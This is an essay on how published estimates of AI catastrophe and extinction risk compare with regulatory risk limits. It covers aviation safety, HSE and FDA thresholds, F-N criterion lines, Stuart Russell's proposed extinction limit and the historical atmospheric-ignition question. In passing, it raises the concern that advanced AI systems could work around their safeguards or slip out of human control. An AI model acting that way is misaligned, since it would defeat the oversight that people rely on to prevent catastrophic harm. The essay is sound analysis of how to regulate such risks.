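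### The Queensland comparison with flying

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares the risk from AI with the risk from flying. He reports that in a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He says that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. He likens the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

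Noetel's article gives the multiples without the working, but it does say that expert forecasters put catastrophic AI risk at 2% to 12% by 2100. Those figures match the 2022 tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters said about 2% and the AI experts 12%. Both figures include the chance of extinction, so one can work out the expected share of humanity killed by counting everyone in the case of extinction and a tenth of humanity otherwise:

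Superforecasters: 0.38% × 1 + 1.62% × 0.1 = 0.54%

AI experts: 3% × 1 + 9% × 0.1 = 3.9%

In a world of 8.2 billion people, these shares come to about 44 million and 320 million expected deaths. Spread over the 75 years from the end of 2025, that is roughly 590,000 and 4.3 million deaths a year. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths a year gives about 4,000 and 28,000, very close to the published multiples. The Dreamliner comparison also fits, since five crashes a day with about 325 people on each plane would kill roughly 590,000 a year. The survey team may have used a different method, but this one accounts for all three figures.

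The choice of figure for aviation deaths makes little difference. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025 and 244 in 2024, and its five-year average is 198. Using the average instead of 150 reduces the 4,000 to about 3,000, and using the 2025 figure reduces it to 1,500.

The share of people killed has a larger effect. The multiple would be about 1,500 if the superforecasters' 2% referred only to events that kill exactly a tenth of humanity, and nearly 15,000 if it referred only to extinction. Noetel's "at least" is reasonable in this respect, because the reconstruction assumes that every disaster short of extinction kills only a tenth of humanity, and some could kill more.

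A more serious problem is that Noetel describes the five crashes a day as the risk Australians currently face, but the calculation takes an average up to 2100. For the period to 2030, the same superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction. Those figures imply about 11,000 expected deaths a year, which is 75 times aviation's toll, or one Dreamliner crash every eleven days. The multiple of 4,000 describes an average year this century, which these forecasts imply is much more dangerous than the present.

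More recent and more pessimistic estimates raise the multiple. Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would mean 82 million expected deaths a year, about 550,000 times as many as in aviation.

Noetel says his expert forecasters have proven track records. That is true of the superforecasters, but the 12% seems to come from the AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer 4,000 over 30,000. Success on short-range questions also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

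The multiples compare the worldwide death tolls of two technologies, not the risks to one person. Spread over 75 years, the superforecasters' figures imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000 for everyone, including people who never use AI. Someone who takes two flights a year has a 1 in 15 million chance of dying on one of them, so their risk from AI is about 1,100 times as high. For someone who takes twenty, it is about 110 times as high.

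None of these corrections brings AI close to the safety of flying. The two death tolls would match only if the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 1 in 730,000 and the chance of any lesser disaster were zero. Almost everyone who publishes an estimate of extinction risk gives a higher one. The claim that AI is less safe than flying is therefore much better supported than any particular estimate of how many times less safe it is.

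It is less clear that Australians want to hold AI to that record. In the same survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the remaining 0.5% would still mean about 3,600 times as many expected deaths a year as flying, though people can support the delay and still find that risk too high. Noetel also reports that half the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to be as safe as flying and would accept a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher for a large enough benefit. The 94% figure is good evidence that people want strict safety rules for AI, but respondents probably weren't thinking of a yearly death rate when they answered.

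## Comparing the result with limits on risk to one person

If the hazard is constant, HSE's limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year mean that an estimated risk of extinction by 2100 is unacceptable above 0.74%, broadly acceptable below 0.0074%, and tolerable in between. If all the risk falls within ten years, these limits drop to about 0.1% and 0.001%.

| Probability of extinction by 2100 | Verdict if the risk is spread evenly | Verdict if it all falls within ten years |
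|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Tolerable, just above the lower boundary | Tolerable, a tenth of the limit |
| 0.1% | Tolerable, about a seventh of the limit | On the limit |
| 1% | Unacceptable, 1.4 times the limit | Unacceptable, ten times the limit |
| 10% | Unacceptable, 14 times the limit | Unacceptable, about 100 times the limit |

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, whoever creates a risk in the middle, "tolerable" region must usually keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% therefore still has a reason to ask developers for more safety work, though not for a ban.

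The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, works out at about half the limit, and the AI experts' 3% at about four times the limit. In the later adversarial collaboration, assuming the catastrophes participants had in mind would kill everyone, the sceptics' 0.12% is well inside the tolerable region and the concerned participants' 20% is about thirty times the limit. The two camps disagree about whether anyone may impose this risk at all, but both estimates are too high to ignore on HSE's scale.

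The AI researchers' medians of 5% and 10% have no stated time period. If these figures referred only to extinction, and the risk were constant, the annual risk would still exceed the limit unless the 5% covered more than about 500 years, or the 10% more than about 1,000 years.

How much these verdicts matter depends on whether HSE's numbers deserve any authority over AI. Other regulators use similar numbers for quite different purposes.

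### Per lifetime, per year and per hour

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits how much of a cancer-causing animal drug may remain in meat, milk and eggs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), it treats a residue as insignificant at the concentration that would give test animals a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (10-6 means one in a million), reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites describe lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as generally acceptable. Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two numbers as HSE, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives them per plant-year, meaning for each year that one plant operates.

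| Hazard and regulator | Limit | Whom it protects | Function | Same risk as a probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug residues in food, FDA | 1 in a million per lifetime (cancer) | Consumers | A risk this low counts as insignificant | 0.0001% |
| Hazardous waste sites, EPA | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per lifetime (cancer) | People exposed to a site | Range of generally acceptable risk | 0.01% to 0.0001% |
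| Hazards in general, HSE | 1 in 10,000 per year (death) | Members of the public | Tolerability limit | 0.74% |
| Hazards in general, HSE | 1 in a million per year (death) | Members of the public | Broadly acceptable below this | 0.0074% |
| Nuclear plants, Britain | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year (death) | Members of the public | Unacceptable above the range, broadly acceptable below it | 0.74% and 0.0074% for one plant |
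| Dams, FERC | 1 in 10,000 per year (death) | The person most at risk | Owner must reduce a higher risk | 0.74% |

The last column treats a lifetime as roughly the 74 years to 2100 and every case of cancer as a death. Because some people survive cancer, the column slightly understates how strict the cancer limits are.

HSE's one in a million is per year, which makes it about seventy times as high as the FDA's one in a million per lifetime. A developer who promised to meet "the one-in-a-million standard" could therefore allow far more risk by choosing HSE's version. HSE's broadly acceptable level is close to the top of the EPA's range. The superforecasters' 0.38% is half HSE's limit but 38 times the top of the EPA's range.

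Under New Jersey's guidance for waste incinerators, which Kelly quotes, an added risk below 1 in a million is negligible and one above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. These figures apparently refer to cancer over a lifetime, whereas HSE's similar limits are annual. Hourly figures are even more misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. A hazard that ran at that rate day and night would carry a risk of about 1 in 114,000 a year, nearly nine times HSE's lower limit of 1 in a million, even though the hourly figure looks a thousand times stricter.

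Regulators also use different limits in different ways. The American safety goals for nuclear power, for example, include one for the risk to individuals living within a mile of a plant. Regulators use these goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, but they don't decide whether a particular plant may run based on the goals alone.

### Where one in a million came from

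Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries, and sales nearly collapsed. The government asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what dose. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan, replied in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety.

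Suppose that 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. If the true risk is P, the chance of that result is (1 − P)^100. Setting this chance at 1% gives P = 4.5%, so the experiment can't rule out a risk just under 4.5%. About 460 million mice without a tumour would be needed to show directly that the risk is below 1 in 100 million.

Mantel and Bryan's solution was to define some tiny risk as "virtual safety" and estimate the dose that would produce it. They used 1 in 100 million as an example and called the choice arbitrary. According to Kelly, Mantel later said, "We just pulled it out of a hat." They cautiously assumed that risk falls slowly as the dose falls. For the 100 healthy mice, this gave a safe dose of 1/8,300 of the dose tested.

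The FDA proposed the same figure for animal drugs in 1973, but adopted 1 in a million in 1977. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of unsigned notes on the official record, quotes the agency's 1979 explanation. The agency had concluded that a limit of 1 in 100 million would keep useful drugs off the market without much gain to public health. It wanted the highest limit that would not significantly increase people's risk of cancer. It found it hard to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and settled on the more cautious figure.

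Other agencies then borrowed the number. When Kelly, a consultant toxicologist, asked officials in 1991 why they used it, none of them knew, and one thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning. Kelly found that the FDA had meant one in a million as a level that was "essentially zero", and had specifically said that this figure did not define the acceptable level of residues. Agencies that treated it as the highest acceptable risk had turned a de minimis level into a tolerability limit. She compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically standing still, and then making that the speed limit.

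Kelly calls the one-in-a-million figure completely arbitrary. It doesn't follow from any scientific finding, but the FDA did give reasons for it. Her claim that there was virtually no public debate also looks doubtful, since she counts two comments on the proposal while the FDA's 1979 account refers to many. The FDA's reasons concerned the value of animal drugs, so they don't help us choose a level for a waste site, let alone for AI.

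*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. Ten regulators using one in a million may therefore be little better evidence that the number is right than one regulator would be.

Agencies' decisions may be more informative than the numbers they quote. Kelly describes a study in which Travis and colleagues estimated the risks in 132 federal regulatory decisions. They concluded that American agencies in effect accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times one in a million. If that is also a lifetime risk, it corresponds to a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is twelve times that.

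The figures behind this average vary widely. Target risks in the EPA's rules for arsenic alone differed by a factor of a million. Kelly attributes much of the inconsistency to public perception, because agencies applied the strictest standards to the hazards people feared most. An agency's inaction is also weak evidence of what risk it considers tolerable. The agency may have left a risk alone because removing it would have cost too much, in which case the decision reflects the threshold for taking that particular measure.

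### Who has to prove what

A limit has little effect until someone decides who must show whether a risk exceeds it. The FDA requires a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

American law on workplace chemicals puts more of the burden on the regulator. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Industry groups challenged the rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in 1980. Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an advocacy group, reports that a plurality of the justices held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" to health before it sets a standard for a toxic substance. According to ELR's case summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the court thought the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million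 was "sketchy at best", though sufficient to support the old limit.

For AI, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than which limit is chosen. Suppose a government adopts HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator must show that AI exceeds it, developers can cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody has a validated way of estimating the risk, and development continues. If developers must show that AI is below the limit, they can't do so for the same reason, and development stops.

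Experience can't settle the matter directly. By Mantel and Bryan's arithmetic, if ten mice all stay healthy in a test, the risk to each could still have been as high as 37%. In the same way, ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 37%. Showing in this way that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 years without a catastrophe.

A developer could try to extrapolate, as Mantel and Bryan did, from failures that are common enough to measure. Mantel and Bryan knew from experience how steeply responses usually rise with the dose for poisons, antibiotics and viruses, and they chose a shallower slope than any of these to be safe. There is no comparable record of how small AI failures relate to large ones, so a developer would have to justify the extrapolation on other grounds, for example by showing that the system lacks the abilities it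 would need to cause a catastrophe.

Mantel and Bryan also warned that insisting on absolute safety can backfire. Because nobody can demonstrate it, people accept an experiment in which nothing went wrong, even if it was too small to rule out a serious risk. The same could happen with AI if a regulator asked only whether tests had found a danger. Stating a limit in advance at least makes everyone ask how large a risk the tests could have missed.

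### Fixing a limit before knowing the result

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* offers several arguments for limits of this kind, including consistency. If a developer measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard. Capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than in another without anyone noticing. But according to the paper, risk estimates would provide this benefit even without a limit.

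Its argument about timing seems stronger. A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. If it has to commit to a standard beforehand, it can't adjust that standard to suit the result. A borrowed limit also has the advantage that the regulators who chose 1 in 10,000 had no stake in any AI company.

When the limit is fixed, developers may be tempted to change their risk estimate instead of the standard. If the limit is 0.74% by 2100 and a developer's analysts estimate 1%, they only need to lower their estimate by about a quarter to meet it. When informed people's estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, an outsider would struggle to show that such a small change was dishonest. The paper suggests bringing in outside assessors and dividing the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, different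 people could estimate how much an AI system helps with devising, acquiring, producing and releasing a weapon, so that none of them estimates the total.

Experts on AI policy seem to share both the interest in limits and the worries about them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

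| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking | 1.23 |
| Limits from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| AI risk limits should draw on limits from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| A developer should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk limit | 1.49 |

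The experts mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries but were slightly more inclined to doubt that those limits would apply. These views are compatible if a borrowed number is only a starting point. The experts were also split on what a limit should do. Their average rating of a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system that exceeds the limit, was exactly zero, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable.

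The survey is weak evidence on whether AI should have limits at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask this directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested thresholds are desirable. About 70% of the people they invited belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

The OECD also helped convene a discussion at the AI Action Summit between AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Its blog post on the event, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, urges caution in comparing AI with those industries because AI systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

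That reply shows that a government can set a limit for a new technology, but not that anyone can tell whether the technology meets it. Nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results into an estimate for the whole plant. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that systems would work around their safeguards, and the failure rates of individual parts don't help much in estimating how likely that is.

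The paper concludes that, for now, a risk limit should inform a decision without determining it. A company that exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or the regulator, run more tests or ask for permission to go ahead. That makes sense when an estimate is close to the limit. When an estimate is far from the limit, even a poor one can be good enough to show whether the risk exceeds it. For example, a government that puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, and thinks this could be ten times too high, would still find the risk above HSE's limit.

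### Benefits, and the number of people exposed

Because HSE's limit ignores benefits, AI could exceed it while making everyone less likely to die in any given year, which would be a strange result. Suppose that new medicines developed with AI would cut the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year, by 2%. That lowers each person's risk by 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose also that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1%, which adds 1 in 7,400 a year. The added risk exceeds the tolerability limit, even though it is smaller than the reduction from the medicines.

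HSE's appeal to individual rights has less force when the people at risk are the ones who benefit. But the benefits of AI would be spread unevenly. Someone who could not afford the new medicines would bear the full risk of extinction and get little in return, and a healthy 20-year-old would gain less from them this year than a sick 80-year-old. The relevant alternative may also be slower, safer development, which might produce the medicines a few years later. American nuclear regulators made a similar comparison when they judged nuclear power against coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

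Regulators have occasionally tried to account for an activity's benefits when setting its risk limit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, shipping regulators used airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. The same method would probably undervalue AI, since companies' revenue doesn't capture benefits such as advances in basic science.

Allowing for AI's benefits would make the limit less strict, but the number of people exposed is a reason to make it stricter. A limit on risk to one person protects the few who live closest to a dam or a factory. If a dam exposed each person in a village of 40 to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, it would cause 0.004 expected deaths a year. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so the same individual risk would mean about 820,000 expected deaths a year. Even the level of risk that HSE calls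 broadly acceptable would mean 8,200 expected deaths a year, more than fifty times the 150 that Noetel gives for commercial flying.

The limit also does not distinguish between deaths that happen separately and deaths that happen together. A technology that kills 820,000 people in scattered accidents every year counts the same under the limit as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody.

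## Applying limits for accidents that kill many people at once

HSE's limits on individual risk treat 8,200 unconnected deaths every year as equivalent to a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies together. Most people would not, because only the second could end humanity.

Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in one event, rather than the risk to each person. *Societal risk criteria*, an article from the safety consultancy Risktec, notes that people may find such an event unacceptable even if the risk to any one of them is very small. HSE concedes that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", partly because hazards that reach those limits also alarm the public, and this alarm often matters far more in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents with many victims.

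### How to build and read an F-N curve

An F-N curve is a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, a chemical works might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 5 people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that kills 40, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a toxic cloud that kills 200.

Analysts build the curve by starting with the worst accident and adding the others in turn. Only the cloud kills 200 or more, so F for 200 deaths is 1 in 50,000. The cloud and the explosion both kill at least 40, so F for 40 deaths is 0.00002 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 8,300. All three accidents kill at least 5, so F for 5 deaths is 0.00112, or about 1 in 890. Analysts plot the result as a descending staircase on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

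A regulator can then judge the works by drawing a criterion line across the same graph:

F = C / N^a

Here C is the highest frequency the regulator allows for accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the death toll rises. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N, so the limit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is steeper when a is larger. The works passes if no part of its curve rises above the line.

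If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that F multiplied by N is then the same everywhere on the line, so the line is neutral about scale. If a = 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This is scale aversion, which means treating one accident with N deaths as worse than N accidents with one death each.

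HSE proposes only one point. It would regard the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Its inspectors needed a whole line, so HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on Britain's major-accident regulations, assumed that the point lay on a line with a = 1. C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. For a line through the same point with a = 2, C would be 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5.

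| Deaths, at least | Yearly frequency at the imagined works | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 890 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 40 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The plant meets the limit set by the neutral line but, because of the toxic cloud, exceeds the one set by the scale-averse line, even though the scale-averse line is less strict about small accidents.

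HSE's limit comes from a political decision about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE did not enforce the limit strictly. According to the withdrawn guidance, its policy was not to compel a firm to reduce a purely societal risk. It sought cheap voluntary improvements, and larger ones when old plant was due for replacement.

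### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Extending the two lines to the death of everyone takes one division each:

a = 1: 0.01 / 8,200,000,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 820 billion a year

a = 2: 0.5 / 8,200,000,000² = 7 × 10⁻²¹, or 1 in 130 billion billion a year

Every published estimate is far above both limits. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100 is more than a million times the limit set by the neutral line.

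In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecasts for AI by 2100 were about 2% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction. Spread evenly over the years, these become 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 20,000 a year, which give two points on an F-N curve. The first is 21 million times above the neutral line and the second 40 million times. The second gap is larger because the forecasters thought a catastrophe with ten times as many deaths was only about five times less likely, whereas on the line it would be ten times less likely.

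Probably no one could show that even the natural risk of human extinction meets the neutral limit. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the natural risk were 1 in 65,000 a year, our species would have had only a 1% chance of lasting that long, so the arithmetic that Mantel and Bryan applied to healthy mice rules out a risk much above that. This bound may be too low, since only a species that survived can look back on its record. The true risk could also be far smaller, but showing from survival alone that it was below 1 in 820 billion a year would take nearly four trillion years, more than 250 times the age of the universe.

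The limit is so low because HSE meant it for a single site. An accident on the neutral line causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever its size, and a country with a hundred hazardous sites would allow that many at each one. HSE's broadly acceptable level of risk applies to each individual, so the total it allows grows with the population and comes to 8,200 expected deaths a year worldwide. The two standards would agree only if AI counted as 820,000 separate sites, and HSE gives no method for deciding how many sites AI should count as.

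The result also depends heavily on the exponent. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 lowers the limit by about 13% for an accident with 200 deaths, but almost sevenfold for extinction. An exponent that seems reasonable for chemical works is therefore no guide to extinction, and neither 10⁻¹² nor 10⁻²⁰ is good evidence of how much extinction risk people should tolerate.

HSE's treatment of new developments may apply to AI better than its line does. HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. This is ten times stricter than its tolerability limit for the public, because refusing planning permission is relatively cheap, while making an existing plant safer for the people already living beside it can be very expensive. A government could likewise set a stricter limit for AI systems that nobody has built yet than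 for ones the economy already depends on. This would only make sense if forgoing the new systems were cheap, which many developers would deny.

These limits also suit smaller AI accidents better than larger ones. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting AI systems by the likelihood and severity of the harm they might cause. They suggest, as an illustration, that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they leave the real cutoffs to society. They think the method fits cyberattacks, because there are records of past incidents and minor attacks will probably come before major ones. They find the severity of losing control over an AI system hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Placing an event on an F-N curve requires an estimate of how many people it would kill.

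### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

HSE has given its staff mixed advice about scale aversion. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judging whether a safety measure costs too much should take into account the prospect of many people "being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance reports that recent research has questioned putting scale aversion into formulas, and favours judging sites by their expected deaths. The two documents are compatible if a large accident counts for more only because it kills more people.

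The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly society will react. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from gas fires, explosions or fumes. That is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but the deaths still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had skipped simple safety checks. HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among the things that matter besides the number of deaths, and no value of *a* can represent them.

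An accident can also affect how many people die later, but an F-N curve records only the deaths it causes directly. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) is an interview with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not regulate effectively without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was therefore the best anyone could hope for. If the executive is right, an accident that killed thousands could save far more people by prompting regulation that prevents a worse one.

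Statisticians also object to criterion lines themselves. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The verdict depends only on the point where a site's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

Under HSE's line with a = 1, a site can fail even though it causes fewer expected deaths than a site that passes. At one hypothetical site, the only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 9,000 a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the site fails, although it causes only 0.011 expected deaths a year. A second hypothetical site has a curve that follows the line exactly from 1 death up to 100. It passes, but it causes 0.052 expected deaths a year, nearly five times as many.

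Evans and Høj (2023) show in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* that the inconsistency appears when an assessor combines two systems. They use the line F = 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Both lie on the line, so each is just tolerable. Together they should also be just tolerable under the sum of their limits, 2/N. But the combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, and for at least 100 deaths it is 0.01 against 0.02, so the pair appears to use only 55% of its allowance.

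An operator could exploit this. If both accidents became 1.5 times as frequent, each system would fail if assessed alone, but the pair would still pass at about 83% of the joint limit. If the regulator instead treated the pair as one system with a single line of 1/N, the original pair would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. Whether the same risks pass therefore depends on what counts as one system. For industry, HSE assesses everything that one company controls on one site as a single activity. For AI, the unit could be a model, a company or the whole industry.

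Evans and Verlander would replace criterion lines with minimising expected disutility, where disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is. Expected disutility is the same however an assessor groups the systems. The rule also allows scale aversion, since a regulator could set the disutility of N deaths at N² instead of N. The inconsistency is therefore a good reason to avoid criterion lines but no reason to think scale aversion is mistaken.

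### Whether extinction needs a limit of its own

Under the neutral line, a catastrophe that kills everyone has to be only 1% rarer than one that kills 99% of humanity, and under the line with a = 2, only 2% rarer. Many people would say the difference between the two is much greater than this. Survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild, find out what went wrong and change their rules, as people have done after industrial disasters, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

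HSE recognises a related concern, the fear of harming future generations irreversibly, but says there is no generally agreed weight to give it. Similarly, the argument from recovery provides a good reason to set a lower limit for extinction than for any disaster with survivors, but it doesn't establish how much lower. That depends partly on the value of people who would otherwise have been born later, which the break-even calculation has to include.

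Russell tells Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

| Standard | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Same risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's tolerability limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 135 |
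| HSE's broadly acceptable level for one person | 1 in a million | 1 in 13,500 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 14 million |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended with a = 1 | 1 in 820 billion | 1 in 11 billion |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended with a = 2 | 1 in 130 billion billion | 1 in 2 billion billion |

Russell's limit is strict compared with those for individuals but very lenient compared with the extended lines. Suppose a meltdown would kill 10,000 people. Extinction would kill 820,000 times as many, so a neutral rule would require it to be 820,000 times rarer, or 1 in 8.2 trillion a year. Russell requires it to be only 10 to 100 times rarer. He may mean that everyone should agree on a limit at least that strict. In that case, the nuclear limit sets a maximum acceptable risk, and other figures besides his would also satisfy it.

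The meltdown figure he starts from also varies. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a conference in Munich where the meltdown figure was one in a million, ten times higher, but the extinction figure was still one in 100 million. This suggests that the nuclear comparison doesn't determine his extinction figure.

The background risk from asteroids may set the limit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony that Russell gave before the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell said that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids "and so on", and he thought that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. Comparing artificial dangers with natural ones has a precedent, since one reason HSE values F-N curves is that they let it compare industrial accidents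 with the natural disasters that society has to live with. An AI risk as small as the asteroid risk would add little to the natural risks people already face.

But a natural benchmark could be much higher than Russell's. The survival record alone is consistent with a total natural risk of up to 1 in 65,000 a year, and a limit set at that level would permit about a 0.11% chance of extinction by 2100. People also can't refuse the risk from asteroids and get nothing in return for it, whereas some might accept a larger risk from a technology that could cure diseases, since only half the respondents in the Queensland survey ruled out a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits. Russell's claim about what humanity would accept therefore needs more evidence than he gives.

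Russell's figures for how far AI exceeds the limit also need more care. A factor of 100,000 to a million fits a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, which would add up to 7% by 2100. In Munich, however, he said that AI was off by a factor of 10 million, which he got by dividing a 10% chance of extinction, with no period attached, by a yearly limit of one in 100 million. The "factor of 10 to 50 million" he mentioned in New Delhi, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), seems to come from the same division with estimates of 10% to 50%. Spread over the years to 2100, a 10% risk exceeds the yearly limit by a factor of about 140,000, and a 50% risk by about 930,000. Factors of 10 million or more would be right only if the whole risk fell within a single year.

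The corrected factors are still large. The superforecasters' 0.38% is one of the lowest estimates from any organised group, yet averaged over the years it covers, it is about 5,000 times Russell's more lenient limit. It would still be too high if that limit were made a thousand times looser.

Russell wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control is below the limit before they release a system. As with HSE's limit, experience couldn't prove this, because it would take about 460 million years without a catastrophe. He also testified that the risk is very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how current systems work. His rule would therefore amount to a ban on these systems. Russell thinks people can build a safe superintelligent system, but by a long and difficult route that the industry isn't taking.

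## What risk physicists accepted for atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Russell's demand that developers show the risk is tiny before proceeding has precedents in physics. Before testing the first atomic bomb in 1945, and again before starting two large particle colliders around the turn of the century, physicists asked whether the experiment might end human life. Only one of the people responsible is known for naming a limit, and it is unclear where his number came from.

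### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse, until the fire spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered with the trip, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

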